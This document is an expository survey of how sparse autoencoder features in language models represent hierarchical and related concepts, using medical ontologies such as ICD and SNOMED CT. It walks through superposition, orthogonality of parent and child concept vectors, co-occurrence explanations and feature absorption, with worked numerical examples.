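# How sparse autoencoder features represent related concepts, in medicine and elsewhere

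## Features, ontologies and what it means for concepts to be organised

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a neural network trained on the internal activity of another, usually much larger, network. The other network's state is a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, nearly all of them non-zero. The SAE converts that list into a much longer one in which only a few entries are non-zero. Many of these entries, which researchers call features, correspond to something a person can name. Examples in *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) include the Byzantine Empire and the symptoms of meningitis. A trained SAE can therefore serve as a rough inventory of what the other network represents.

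A list of features does not show how the features relate to one another. Physicians know that pneumonia is a lung disease, that bacteria can cause it and that amoxicillin treats some cases. Large formal catalogues called ontologies record such facts. The features of an SAE might be arranged in a similar way, in a different way, or in no way that a physician would recognise. Medicine is a good field for studying this question because its ontologies are unusually detailed. The answer depends a good deal on which ontology researchers compare the features with and how they define "organised".

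### The residual stream and why its numbers are hard to read

Most of the models in question are transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and carries one vector per token from layer to layer. Each layer computes something from that vector and adds the result back to it. *mechanistic interpretability part 4* (2025), a tutorial, writes the update as

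$$x^{(l)} = x^{(l-1)} + \sum_k c_k^{(l)}\big(x^{(l-1)}\big)$$

where $x^{(l)}$ is the vector after layer $l$ and $c_k^{(l)}$ is the output of the layer's $k$-th component. Some components are attention heads, which bring in information from other tokens; the others are multilayer perceptron (MLP) blocks, which transform each token's vector on its own. The running total is the residual stream, a term that Bau Lab, in its course notes, traces to Anthropic's "A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits". At the token "pneumonia" in "bacterial pneumonia", for instance, an attention head can add what it found at "bacterial" to a vector that already holds the meaning of the noun.

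Reading such a dense representation one number at a time mostly fails. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, describe a neuron in an image model that responds to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars, and a neuron in their own small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Such neurons are usually called polysemantic. *Glyph* (2026), which applies SAEs to patient data, describes the same problem in clinical models, where single dimensions mix unrelated clinical concepts. Conversely, the information for one concept, such as "heart failure", lies across many numbers at once, as Metzger, Patil and colleagues (2026) explain for medical readers in *Application of Sparse Autoencoders to Enhance Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models*.

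We have even less reason to expect individual meaning from the coordinates of the residual stream than from the neurons inside an MLP block. Given the mathematics of the architecture, the coordinates should be arbitrary, no more likely to carry information than random directions. In practice they are somewhat special, and *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* tentatively attributes this to a detail of the optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts the weights in training.

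The leading explanation of polysemantic neurons is superposition. A space of $d$ dimensions has room for only $d$ mutually perpendicular directions, but it has room for a great many nearly perpendicular ones. A network can therefore give each of $n > d$ features its own direction, with some interference between them. Interference is low if features are sparse, meaning that few are active on any one input, because most collisions then never happen. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) points out that when features far outnumber neurons, not every feature can have its own neuron. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that the architecture fixes the coordinate axes while training picks the feature directions, and nothing forces these directions to line up with the axes.

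Superposition may not be the only reason a neuron responds to several features. Bricken and colleagues work through a case with a single on-off neuron and four mutually exclusive features, each of which predicts a different next token. If the neuron is on for only one feature, the average loss is about 0.8; if it is on for two, the loss falls to about 0.7. Training therefore favours the mixed neuron even though no two features are ever active together. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), which studied superposition in small artificial networks, expects superposition itself to carry over to real models but treats its results on geometry as much more uncertain. Those results would bear most directly on how related concepts are positioned relative to one another.

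### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE is an attempt to recover the feature directions from the dense vectors alone, without labels. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, state the standard version. For a residual-stream vector $x$ with $d$ numbers and a dictionary of $n$ features, the encoder computes

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(x - b_{\mathrm{pre}}) + b_{\mathrm{enc}}\big)$$

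and the decoder rebuilds the input from the result:

$$\hat{x} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\, z + b_{\mathrm{pre}}$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The matrix $W_{\mathrm{enc}}$ has one row per feature, $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ has one column per feature, and the $b$ terms are learned offsets. The sparse code $z$ is usually far longer than $x$. *SCALE* (2026), a study of cancer histopathology, expands image vectors of 1,536 numbers into 12,288 features. The largest SAE of Gao and colleagues, trained on the residual stream of GPT-4, has 16 million features.

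Two goals pull against each other in training. In the L1 version the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second penalises the sum of the activations, which pushes most of them to zero, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the push. The second term also shrinks the activations that should stay. For an input that consists of one feature at strength 1, with $\lambda = 0.2$, the loss $(1 - z)^2 + 0.2z$ is smallest at $z = 0.9$, so the SAE underestimates the feature's strength by a tenth even when it has found the right direction.

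The TopK version avoids this by fixing the number of active features in advance:

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(x - b_{\mathrm{pre}})\big), \qquad \mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert_2^2$$

TopK keeps the $k$ largest values and sets the rest to zero, so it needs no sparsity penalty. Gao and colleagues found that it reconstructs better than the L1 version at equal sparsity. *Glyph* uses TopK with a dictionary of 8,192 features.

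Neither loss includes a term for meaning. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide SAE with one active feature per input could reconstruct everything perfectly by having a feature for every possible vector, but it would have no structure. Any order among the features must come from the dense representations or arise as a by-product of sparsity. The by-products include feature splitting, in which several narrow features replace a broad one, and absorption, in which a general feature stays inactive because a specific one already carries its content.

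### What a single feature consists of

Writing the decoder out column by column shows what a feature contributes:

$$\hat{x} = b_{\mathrm{pre}} + \sum_j z_j(x)\, d_j$$

*When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) defines feature $j$ as a pair consisting of an activation $z_j(x)$, a number that varies with the input, and a decoder direction $d_j$, a vector that stays fixed after training. The paper, like many others, uses "latent" for what this report calls a feature. If a feature for pulmonary oedema has activation 4 on some token, it adds $4d_j$ to the reconstruction there. SAE training commonly holds every direction to length 1 to keep activations comparable. Without that constraint, as *Llama Scope* (2024) explains, an SAE could shrink its activations and compensate with longer decoder columns.

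The encoder row that detects a feature need not point the same way as the decoder direction that reconstructs it. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) measured a mean cosine of 0.57 between the two (1 means the same direction, 0 means perpendicular). They differed more for features with close neighbours, probably because the encoder has to distinguish each feature from similar ones. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes how a decoder direction can be correct while its feature almost never activates, because TopK keeps only the largest activations and those belong to other features.

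Peng and colleagues distinguish a feature, which is a numerical value, from a concept, which is a quality that people describe in language. Somebody has to name the feature by matching it to a concept, typically by looking at the inputs on which it is most active, and people can disagree about the match. Metzger and colleagues imagine a feature that activates on "chest pain", "ST segment" and "troponin", which one physician might label myocardial infarction and another unstable angina. These diagnoses have different places in an ontology, so the choice of label partly determines where the feature is supposed to belong before anyone tests it.

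### ICD, SNOMED CT, UMLS and WordNet

The International Classification of Diseases (ICD), which the World Health Organization maintains, is built largely for statistics and billing. Governments use it to count causes of death and illness, and hospitals and insurers use national versions to settle payments. Counting works best if every case falls into exactly one category, so the tabular ICD gives each code a single parent. For example, ICD-10 puts tuberculosis of the lung in the chapter on infectious diseases, but most bacterial pneumonias in the chapter on the respiratory system.

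SNOMED CT, a terminology for electronic health records, lets a concept have several parents because its categories don't need to be mutually exclusive. Bacterial pneumonia, for example, comes under both pneumonia and bacterial infection. SNOMED CT also records non-taxonomic relations, such as bacterial pneumonia's finding site (the lung) and causative agent (bacteria). Software can follow these links in the same way as it follows the hierarchy.

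The Unified Medical Language System (UMLS) of the US National Library of Medicine combines many vocabularies, including ICD and SNOMED CT. It gives all the terms for a concept, such as "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction", the same identifier. It also keeps the relations from its sources, including links from drugs to the diseases they may treat. A drawback of combining so many vocabularies is that they do not always agree on which concepts belong under which broader ones.

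WordNet, from Princeton University, does a comparable job for general English. It groups synonyms into sets and arranges the sets mainly by is-a links, so that "dog" comes under both "canine" and "domestic animal". It also includes part-whole links, but records very little about causes or uses.

The choice of ontology can decide the result of a study. Suppose an SAE represents lung tuberculosis and bacterial pneumonia as closely related. This would be an error if judged by distance in the ICD tree, where the two are in different chapters, but a success if judged by SNOMED CT, where both are bacterial infections of the lung.

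### Taxonomic and conceptual relations

A taxonomic relation is an is-a link between a general concept and a more specific one. For example, pneumonia is a lung disease, and amoxicillin is a penicillin. A conceptual relation is any other link in meaning, such as that amoxicillin treats pneumonia, pneumonia causes fever, or pneumonia affects the lung.

Psychologists of language draw a closely related distinction between words that are taxonomically similar and words that are thematically related. *Disentangling Similarity and Relatedness in Topic Models* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with everyday examples. Dog and wolf are taxonomically similar because they share defining properties, and one word can often replace the other. Dog and bone are thematically related because they play complementary parts in the same scene. In medicine, bacterial and viral pneumonia are taxonomically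 similar, as children of the same parent concept, while pneumonia and amoxicillin are thematically related.

Measurements show that similarity and relatedness are different kinds of closeness. Xiao and colleagues used a benchmark of 659 word pairs that people had rated for both, and compared the ratings with a WordNet measure that scores two words by how deep in the hierarchy their nearest common ancestor lies. The rank correlation was 0.62 with rated similarity and −0.37 with rated relatedness. Distances between the word vectors of BERT, a language model from 2018, correlated weakly and about equally with both (0.23 and 0.24). A dense representation can therefore blend the two, and a test that uses only is-a distances will miss relatedness. Shared context is distinct from both. "Hot" and "cold" appear in much the same sentences, so they are close in many statistical models, though they don't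 play complementary parts in a scene.

Studies of SAEs do not always make this distinction. Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, define a hierarchy by generality, where the presence of the specific concept typically implies the presence of the general one. Their definition covers "tennis is a sport", but they also place "tennis racket" under "tennis", which is not an is-a link. A medical equivalent would be placing "inhaler" under "asthma". A hierarchy in their sense can include many conceptual relations, so evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for a taxonomy.

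### Three questions about organisation

"Related concepts are organised together in the SAE" can mean at least three things.

Concepts can be organised in the sense that related features have similar decoder directions. The cosine between $d_j$ and $d_k$ measures this similarity and can be computed from the SAE's weights without running the model. It shows whether two features add similar vectors to the reconstruction. *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery* (2026) stresses that it does not show whether they are active on the same tokens.

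Another is that related features activate together. Suvorikova and colleagues measure this co-activation by

$$\rho(j,k) = \frac{\mathbb{E}[z_j z_k]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[z_j^2]\,\mathbb{E}[z_k^2]}}$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over inputs. The value is 0 if the two features are never active on the same input and 1 if their activations always rise and fall in proportion. Much depends on what counts as an input: features for "pneumonia" and "amoxicillin" may be active in the same clinical note and never on the same token. The measure is also symmetric, which suits parent and child poorly. Suppose that a child feature is active only where its parent is, at equal strength, and that those inputs hold 4% of the parent's total squared activation. Then $\rho$ is only 0.2, although the child's presence guarantees the parent's. Grandien and colleagues use a one-way measure for this reason among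 others: the share of inputs with an active child on which the parent is active too.

The last compares concepts rather than features. A researcher gives the model two terms, takes the sparse code of each, and measures how similar the codes are. Representational similarity analysis does this for many terms, then correlates the resulting table of distances with one from an ontology.

Suvorikova and colleagues prove that the first two questions can have opposite answers, even in an SAE that reconstructs its inputs without error. In one construction, all inputs lie along a single direction, and one feature handles the weak inputs while another handles the strong ones. These features have identical decoder directions but are never active together. In the other, two features have perpendicular decoder directions, and every input is an equal mixture of the two directions, so the features are always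 active together.

A small invented example introduces the third question. In it, an SAE has features for bacterial pneumonia, viral pneumonia and antibiotic treatment. The two pneumonia directions have a cosine of 0.9, and the antibiotic direction is perpendicular to both. In a collection of notes, each patient has one kind of pneumonia, and all the patients with bacterial pneumonia, but no others, receive antibiotics. For simplicity, any feature that is active on a note has activation 1. The researcher also gives the model the terms "bacterial pneumonia", "viral pneumonia" and "amoxicillin" separately, and each term activates only the corresponding feature.

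| Pair | Cosine of decoder directions | Co-activation over the notes | Cosine of the terms' sparse codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bacterial and viral pneumonia | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Bacterial pneumonia and antibiotic treatment | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Bacterial and viral pneumonia, after adding a general pneumonia feature | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |

This SAE looks taxonomic if we compare feature directions, since the two diseases lie close together and the drug lies apart. Co-activation instead follows treatment, a conceptual relation. The sparse codes at first show neither relation. The last row adds a feature for pneumonia in general, which has an activation of 3 on both disease terms, alongside each specific feature's activation of 1. This makes the codes for the two disease terms nearly parallel, although the two specific features have not changed.

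The algebra explains why dense and sparse representations of the same two terms can disagree. Leaving out the offset, the inner product of two reconstructed dense vectors is

$$\sum_j \sum_k z_j(x)\, z_k(y)\, \langle d_j, d_k\rangle$$

while the inner product of the sparse codes is only $\sum_j z_j(x)\, z_j(y)$. Two different features with similar directions add to the first sum and add nothing to the second. Bacterial and viral pneumonia can therefore be neighbours in the residual stream and strangers in the sparse code, unless some feature is active for both.

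In real SAEs, direction and activation similarity may agree more than they do in these constructions. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) compared two SAEs for the small language model GPT-2, with 768 and 1,536 features. Among pairs of features with a decoder cosine above 0.5, the two kinds of similarity agreed closely (R² = 0.87). But each pair had one feature from each SAE, and many of the closest pairs are probably the same feature found twice. The result is therefore weak evidence about two different features in one SAE, such as those for a disease and the drug that treats it.

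## How dense representations encode hierarchies

When an SAE's sparse code lacks a clear taxonomy, the SAE is the cause only if its dense inputs had one. Most of the evidence about dense representations comes from general vocabulary, and the most exact claim concerns the angle between a parent concept and its children.

### The orthogonality condition

*The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2024) studies the last step of a language model. At this step, the model has one vector $\ell$ for the text so far and a vector $g(y)$, called the unembedding, for every token $y$ in its vocabulary. The inner product $\ell \cdot g(y)$ is the token's logit, and a higher logit makes the token more likely to come next. Park and colleagues first whiten the space of unembeddings, which means they shift and rescale it until the unembeddings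 spread equally in all directions.

They define a concept by its words. Mammal is below animal because every mammal word is also an animal word. A vector $\ell_w$ represents the concept $w$ if adding it to the context makes the words of $w$ more likely but leaves the odds among the subtypes of $w$ alone. Pushing the model towards "animal", for example, should not favour mammals over birds. It follows that all words under $w$ have the same inner product with $\ell_w$, and that all other words have an inner product of zero. Park and colleagues use the shared value to give each concept vector a length as well as a direction. They then prove that for every concept $z$ below $w$,

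$$\ell_w \cdot (\ell_z - \ell_w) = 0$$

The child's vector is therefore the parent's vector plus something perpendicular to it.

Suppose that pneumonia has the vector (2, 0, 0), bacterial pneumonia (2, 1, 0) and viral pneumonia (2, 0, 1). Bacterial pneumonia minus pneumonia is (0, 1, 0), whose inner product with (2, 0, 0) is zero, and the same holds for viral pneumonia. If bacterial pneumonia were at (3, 1, 0) instead, the difference would be (1, 1, 0) and the inner product would be 2. The orthogonality condition would fail, so moving a representation towards pneumonia in general would also move it towards the bacterial kind.

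The alternatives within a category, such as mammal, bird, reptile and fish, form the corners of a polytope, a flat-sided shape. In the pneumonia example, the polytope is just the line segment from (2, 1, 0) to (2, 0, 1), which is perpendicular to the parent's vector.

An SAE could describe these three vectors with either of two dictionaries. The first has a direction for each concept, and these directions lie close together, with a cosine of 0.89 between parent and child and 0.8 between the siblings. The second has a direction for pneumonia and one for each difference, (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), all mutually perpendicular. Park and colleagues expect an SAE to have trouble separating the directions in the first dictionary and suggest that the second would be just as interpretable. But in the second, the features specific to bacterial and viral pneumonia have a decoder cosine of zero, so the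 dense vectors can encode a taxonomy even when the decoder directions look unrelated.

### The WordNet test and its controls

Park and colleagues tested the theory on Gemma-2B, a small open language model from Google, using the 593 noun and 364 verb concepts in WordNet that had at least 50 words in the model's vocabulary. They estimated each concept's vector from 70% of its words and projected the held-out words onto it, on a scale where the theory predicts 1 for members and 0 for other words. Held-out members scored near 1 and random words near 0. When they shuffled the vectors among the words, the held-out members also scored about 0. Results for the larger LLaMA-3-8B were much the same.

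The cosine between each parent and the child-minus-parent difference was close to zero, as predicted. This is hard to interpret because random vectors in Gemma's 2,048 dimensions are nearly perpendicular anyway. Replacing the true parent with a random concept moved the cosine far from zero, but this follows from arithmetic, because if $u$ and $v$ are perpendicular and equally long, the cosine between $u - v$ and $v$ is −0.71. The control shows that the child's vector contains the parent's vector. Nested word lists could produce that result regardless of how the model represents the concepts, and shuffled vectors also passed the test when Park and colleagues used the full lists.

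They therefore drew a separate 70% sample of words for each concept, so that the child's list was no longer a subset of the parent's. The real vectors still gave cosines near zero, while the shuffled ones gave around −0.2. A rough calculation that assumes perpendicular word vectors, simple averages and a child with a third of its parent's words gives a similar figure, about −0.19, from the sampling alone. In the real model, then, mammal words missing from the animal sample still carried the animal component.

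The LessWrong critique *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* argues that the geometry is trivial. The original code produces similar plots for categories of random objects, for an untrained unembedding matrix, and for joy and sadness, which one would expect to point in opposite directions. The post illustrates why with six letters whose vectors are perpendicular. The letters a, b and c are "bleggs", and a alone is a "lant". If a category's vector is the average of its members, the blegg vector has an inner product of 1/3 with both itself and the lant vector, so the condition holds exactly for a meaningless hierarchy. The post uses sums instead of averages, and this part of the example fails for sums. Polytopes are even easier to obtain, because a handful of random vectors in a high-dimensional space almost always form the corners of one.

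The critique is right that polytopes and plots of perpendicular vectors are weak evidence. But it does not explain why the trained model's vectors place held-out words in the right categories when shuffled vectors do not, or why sibling categories have similar vectors. The categories "mammal" and "bird" share no words, yet their vectors are similar in the trained model and nearly perpendicular after shuffling.

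Park and colleagues also added the difference between two parent concepts to the context. Moving from plant to animal raised the logits of animal words relative to plant words by 5.13 on average, and changed the balance between mammal and reptile words by −0.06. The mammal–reptile change had a standard deviation of 1.22, so many individual word pairs did shift. The change in logits is the same whatever the text, so it can be calculated from the unembeddings alone and is little evidence of how the model processes a sentence.

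The whitening method has two main limits for comparison with SAEs. It works only at the final layer, whereas researchers often train SAEs on the residual stream at earlier layers. It also requires every concept word to be a single token, which excludes most disease names.

### Hierarchy from word co-occurrence

Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, derive much the same geometry from how often words appear near one another. If $P_{ij}$ is the probability that words $i$ and $j$ occur in the same short window of text, and $P_i$ and $P_j$ are their separate probabilities, then

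$$M_{ij} = \frac{P_{ij} - P_i P_j}{\tfrac{1}{2}(P_{ij} + P_i P_j)}$$

measures how much more often they meet than chance would predict. On average this excess fell roughly exponentially with the number of WordNet links between the words. Word2vec, an early method of computing word vectors, in effect takes its coordinates from the leading eigenvectors of this table. If $M_{ij}$ depends only on distance in the tree, the tree determines the vectors.

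One of their examples has organism at the top, plant and animal below it, and flower, tree, bird and fish at the bottom. Swapping the plant branch with the animal branch changes none of the distances. Because of this symmetry, the eigenvectors can be chosen so that each either treats the two branches alike or gives them opposite signs, and the same goes for bird and fish. Nava and Wyart prove that the leading splits run from coarse to fine. The decay they fitted, $1.967\,e^{-1.235\,d}$ at distance $d$, gives the following leading components for this tree:

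| Component | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|
| Same sign for all seven words | 3.5 |
| Plants against animals | 2.7 |
| Flower against tree | 1.8 |
| Bird against fish | 1.8 |

A component's eigenvalue is the amount of the vectors' spread that it accounts for. The last two eigenvalues are equal, so their components may mix in real data.

To test the prediction more widely, Nava and Wyart sampled up to 5,000 subtrees of 15 words for each eligible root word in WordNet. The leading components of both word2vec vectors and Gemma-2B's unembeddings overlapped with the predicted ones far more than they did after shuffling. They then ran Park and colleagues' orthogonality test on vectors built only from the fitted decay curve, without a language model. The child-minus-parent differences were again almost perpendicular to the parents, though not exactly, even without noise.

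### Longer names and intermediate layers

Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, looked inside four Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Their method, linear hierarchical encoding, handles names of several tokens. For a prompt such as "Osaka is part of", it approximates the model's computation from the child's vector $s$ to the parent's vector by a linear map:

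$$R(s) = Ws + b$$

Each level of each hierarchy has its own map. Running the map backwards from the vector for "Japan" gives a direction that children of Japan should share. The method assigns a child to the parent whose direction has the largest inner product with the child's vector. The researchers trained on some branches and tested on others, for example training on Europe, the Americas and Oceania and testing on Asia and Africa. They kept only facts that the model already answered correctly.

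In Llama 3.1 8B, the method chose the right parent for 72% of organisms, 89% of people and 93% of organisations, but only 68% of locations and 52% of research topics. A standard linear classifier was right for between 36% and 72%, although it had seen part of the test data. Errors at one level did not always carry over to the next. For example, the method correctly placed the dolphin among the cetaceans, but then assigned it to the fish instead of the mammals. Some of the hierarchies are part-whole relations rather than taxonomies, such as Osaka being part of Japan.

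A probe can read the hierarchy accurately even if the model does not use it. To test whether the model does, Sakata and colleagues edited the child's vector at every layer, subtracting the old parent's direction and adding a new one. They counted an edit as successful when the new parent became the more probable answer. In Llama 3.1 8B, edits succeeded for 57% of organisms and 67% of locations. High probe accuracy often did not come with high editing success. On a set of organisms that all four models knew, Qwen3 14B reached 80% probe accuracy but only 12% editing success, compared with 90% and 65% for Llama 3.2 3B.

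The scores peaked when the maps used about 150 to 250 dimensions, out of several thousand in the model. Maps trained on one domain could often be used to read another domain fairly well, but they were much worse at changing the model's answers there. The concept directions were still arranged similarly across domains. Two hierarchical domains were 1.88 apart on average by a measure that compares the shapes of point clouds, while a hierarchical domain and a collection of ordinary nouns were 4.87 apart. An SAE trained on such activations might therefore have a "more general than" pattern in each domain without any single feature for it.

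### Function or text statistics

Park and colleagues start from what a concept vector should do, and Nava and Wyart start from word counts, but their accounts conflict less than they may seem to. Under the orthogonality theorem, a vector that changes a concept cleanly must have this geometry. The theorem does not explain why training would produce such vectors. Nava and Wyart offer an explanation and conclude that the geometry may help the model function but does not arise for that reason.

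Their result means that orthogonality is not evidence of a special code for hierarchy, because word counts are enough to produce it. It is less clear whether word counts are the whole cause in Gemma, since the theory covers word2vec and not the training of transformers. Even if a model acquires a taxonomy from word statistics, it could still rely on that taxonomy to answer questions, and the successful edits by Sakata and colleagues suggest that models do rely on some of these directions. But an edit that changes the answer for an Indian city from "India" to "Japan" might only change one stored fact.

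Better tests would distinguish between the two explanations. Researchers could compare pairs of terms that co-occur equally often but are related differently, such as two kinds of pneumonia versus pneumonia and amoxicillin. If co-occurrence alone determines the geometry, the terms in both pairs should be equally close. Researchers could also invent a disease, state in the prompt that it is a form of pneumonia, and check whether its vector acquires the pneumonia component. Because the invented name has no co-occurrence history, counts for that word could not explain the result. A stricter version of the editing experiment would add a parent's vector at an intermediate layer and check that the answers change for all its descendants while the odds between siblings stay the same.

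### Concepts with several parents

A tree fits SNOMED CT poorly because a concept there can have several parents. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (Xiong, 2026) proposes a geometry that allows multiple parents. It borrows from formal concept analysis, which defines a concept by a set of objects together with all the attributes they share. In this geometry, each attribute has a direction and a threshold that divide the model's space in two, and a concept is the region where all its attributes hold. Adding an attribute shrinks the region and makes the concept more specific, so bacterial pneumonia can lie inside the regions for both pneumonia and bacterial infection.

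In practice the boundaries are soft. Xiong projects a term onto every attribute direction, scales the resulting profile $\pi$ to length 1, and scores how far concept $A$ falls under concept $B$:

$$\mathrm{Inclusion}(A \sqsubseteq B) = \frac{\sum_m \phi(\pi_B(m))\,\sigma(\pi_A(m))}{\sum_m \phi(\pi_B(m))}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\phi(x) = \log(1 + e^x)$, which gives more weight to the attributes that are strong in $B$. Suppose there are only two attributes, lung inflammation and bacterial cause. Pneumonia has the profile (1, 0) and bacterial pneumonia (0.71, 0.71). The score for bacterial pneumonia under pneumonia, which is the correct order, is 0.67, only slightly higher than the 0.62 for the reverse.

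Xiong tested the idea on WordNet's animals, plants, foods, events and cognitive concepts, and reports that the embeddings recover lattice structure. The paper also proves that thresholded attributes yield a lattice, but this adds little support because any table of objects and attributes yields one. The evidence therefore depends on whether the recovered table is correct. GPT-4o, another language model, supplied both the attributes and the labels, so agreement between the table and the labels could partly reflect similarities between language models.

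### ICD and ATC links in medical embeddings

Song, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *SMI*, make a direct comparison for medical codes, using ICD codes for diagnoses and the Anatomical Therapeutic Chemical (ATC) classification for drugs, which has five levels from body system to substance. Their baseline without ontology training is BioBERT, a language model trained on biomedical articles, which turns each code's text description into a vector. BioBERT placed codes closer to their true parent than to unrelated codes 85.1% of the time at the coarsest ICD level and 58.6% at the finest. It also did worse on rarer codes.

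SMI itself involves no training. It adds up the BioBERT-style vectors of a code and all its ancestors, so the vector for type 2 diabetes with kidney complications also includes those for type 2 diabetes and endocrine disease. A variant, SMI-W, weights the levels differently. Song and colleagues compared both with models trained on curated medical knowledge. SapBERT learned from sets of synonyms in UMLS, BERGAMOT from a biomedical knowledge graph, and HiTs from ontology hierarchies. The table gives F-scores, which combine precision (the share of predicted links that are real) and recall (the share of real links found).

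| Method | Links within ICD | Links within ATC | Diagnosis to drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| BioBERT | 43.4 | 48.1 | 52.9 |
| SapBERT | 67.1 | 74.5 | 52.9 |
| BERGAMOT | 68.3 | 74.2 | 51.7 |
| HiTs | 65.3 | 73.7 | 53.2 |
| SMI | 69.2 | 74.9 | 57.0 |
| SMI-W | 71.5 | 77.5 | 57.6 |

A few of the F-scores in the paper's main table don't match the precision and recall printed beside them, so the F-scores above are calculated from those two values. This raises BERGAMOT's score on ICD from 55.3 to 68.3, within a point of SMI.

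SMI's lead on the ICD and ATC links is unsurprising because its vectors contain the ancestors it is tested on. The same circularity affects its clustering results, where SMI groups diagnoses by major disease category much better than BioBERT does. SapBERT's results are more informative because it learned synonyms, not parent-child links, and still gained about 24 points on ICD and 26 on ATC. Much of BioBERT's weakness may therefore come from how it represents medical names rather than from a lack of hierarchical knowledge.

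Song and colleagues also examined the differences between child and parent vectors, which are central to Park and colleagues' theory. Pairs of differences for the same clinical modifier had a mean cosine similarity of 0.655, compared with 0.080 for different modifiers. This is consistent with a child vector being its parent vector plus a reusable component, but codes with the same modifier also tend to share words in their descriptions, which could produce some of the similarity.

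Curated medical knowledge made the taxonomic relations in these dense embeddings much easier to recover, but it helped little with the links from diagnoses to drugs, the one conceptual relation in the comparison. On those links, SapBERT, BERGAMOT and HiTs score within about a point of plain BioBERT, and even SMI-W gains less than five points. BioBERT is small and old by current standards, so a larger model might set a considerably higher baseline for both kinds of relation.

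## What the sparsity objective does to general and specific concepts

An SAE can fail to capture a taxonomy that is clearly present in the dense vectors it was trained on. This can happen because training rewards accurate reconstruction from few active features, and an SAE can accurately reconstruct a vector for bacterial pneumonia without activating any feature for pneumonia in general.

### Why one feature can replace two

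Let $p$ and $b$ be perpendicular unit vectors, with $p$ standing for pneumonia and $b$ for what distinguishes bacterial pneumonia from pneumonia in general. Park and colleagues' theorem predicts this geometry except for the lengths, which are 1 here for simplicity. Bacterial pneumonia always implies pneumonia, so the SAE receives $p$ when a text mentions pneumonia without a cause, $p + b$ when it mentions bacterial pneumonia, and zero otherwise.

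An SAE with two features can give them the directions $p$ and $b$. It can also keep $p$ and replace $b$ with $d = (p+b)/\sqrt{2}$, which has length 1 too. Both dictionaries reconstruct every input exactly, but their costs differ:

| | Features $p$ and $b$ | Features $p$ and $d$ |
|---|---|---|
| Activations on $p$ | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
| Activations on $p+b$ | 1 and 1 | 0 and √2 |
| L1 cost on $p+b$ | 2 | √2 ≈ 1.41 |
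| Active features on $p+b$ | 2 | 1 |

The costs differ only when both concepts are present, so the expected saving in the L1 term is

$$(2-\sqrt{2})\,P(\text{both}) \approx 0.59\,P(\text{both})$$

With $\lambda = 0.2$ and both concepts present on 5% of inputs, the loss falls by about 0.006 on average. This reduction is tiny, but nothing else in the loss favours separate features. A TopK SAE has no L1 term, but it can use the freed place among its $k$ active features for another concept in the same input, which improves reconstruction.

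The dictionary with the lower sparsity penalty is an example of absorption. Its encoder can detect the parent with the row $p - b$, whose inner product is 1 with $p$ and 0 with $p+b$. The feature's decoder direction is still that of pneumonia, but its activation now means "pneumonia, not known to be bacterial". Someone naming the feature from its strongest examples would probably call it "pneumonia" and not notice that it doesn't activate for bacterial pneumonia.

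Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, named the effect and proved that the sparsity loss falls steadily as the child's decoder direction takes on more of the parent's. With unit directions, the L1 cost on $p+b$ is

$$1-\delta+\sqrt{1+\delta^2}$$

where $\delta$ runs from 0 (separate features) to 1 (full absorption). It decreases all the way, so small steps of training can lead there. The published proof lets the child's decoder vector grow longer than 1, which makes the saving the whole of $P(\text{both})$ instead of 0.59 of it.

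Sparsity favours a dictionary with one direction per concept over a dictionary with a general direction and perpendicular directions for the differences. If pneumonia is at (2, 0, 0) and bacterial pneumonia is at (2, 1, 0), the L1 penalty for bacterial pneumonia is 2.24 with the first dictionary and 3 with the second. Park and colleagues expected an SAE to have trouble separating the directions in the first dictionary.

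The argument assumes that the child never occurs without its parent. If $b$ sometimes occurred alone, the features $p$ and $d$ could not rebuild it, because activations cannot be negative. At least half of its squared length would be missing. For an SAE, the assumption holds only if the model's vector contains the pneumonia component every time a text mentions bacterial pneumonia. An ontology cannot guarantee this, even though its implication from child to parent has no exceptions.

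### Toy data and the spelling task

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues first tested the idea on artificial data with four concepts, represented by mutually perpendicular directions in 50 dimensions. An SAE with four features recovered all four concepts when they occurred independently. They then made one concept, the child, occur only when another, the parent, was present. The parent's feature switched off whenever the child was present, and the decoder direction of the child's feature combined the two concepts. The features for the two unrelated concepts did not change.

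The same pattern appeared without an L1 penalty in a test with 12 concepts and a batch TopK SAE, which fixes the average number of active features. Absorption also occurred, though only partially, when the hierarchy had rare exceptions. When the child occurred without the parent 5% of the time, the parent's feature activated at 0.67 instead of 1 on inputs with both concepts. This partial effect is related to what other researchers call soft absorption.

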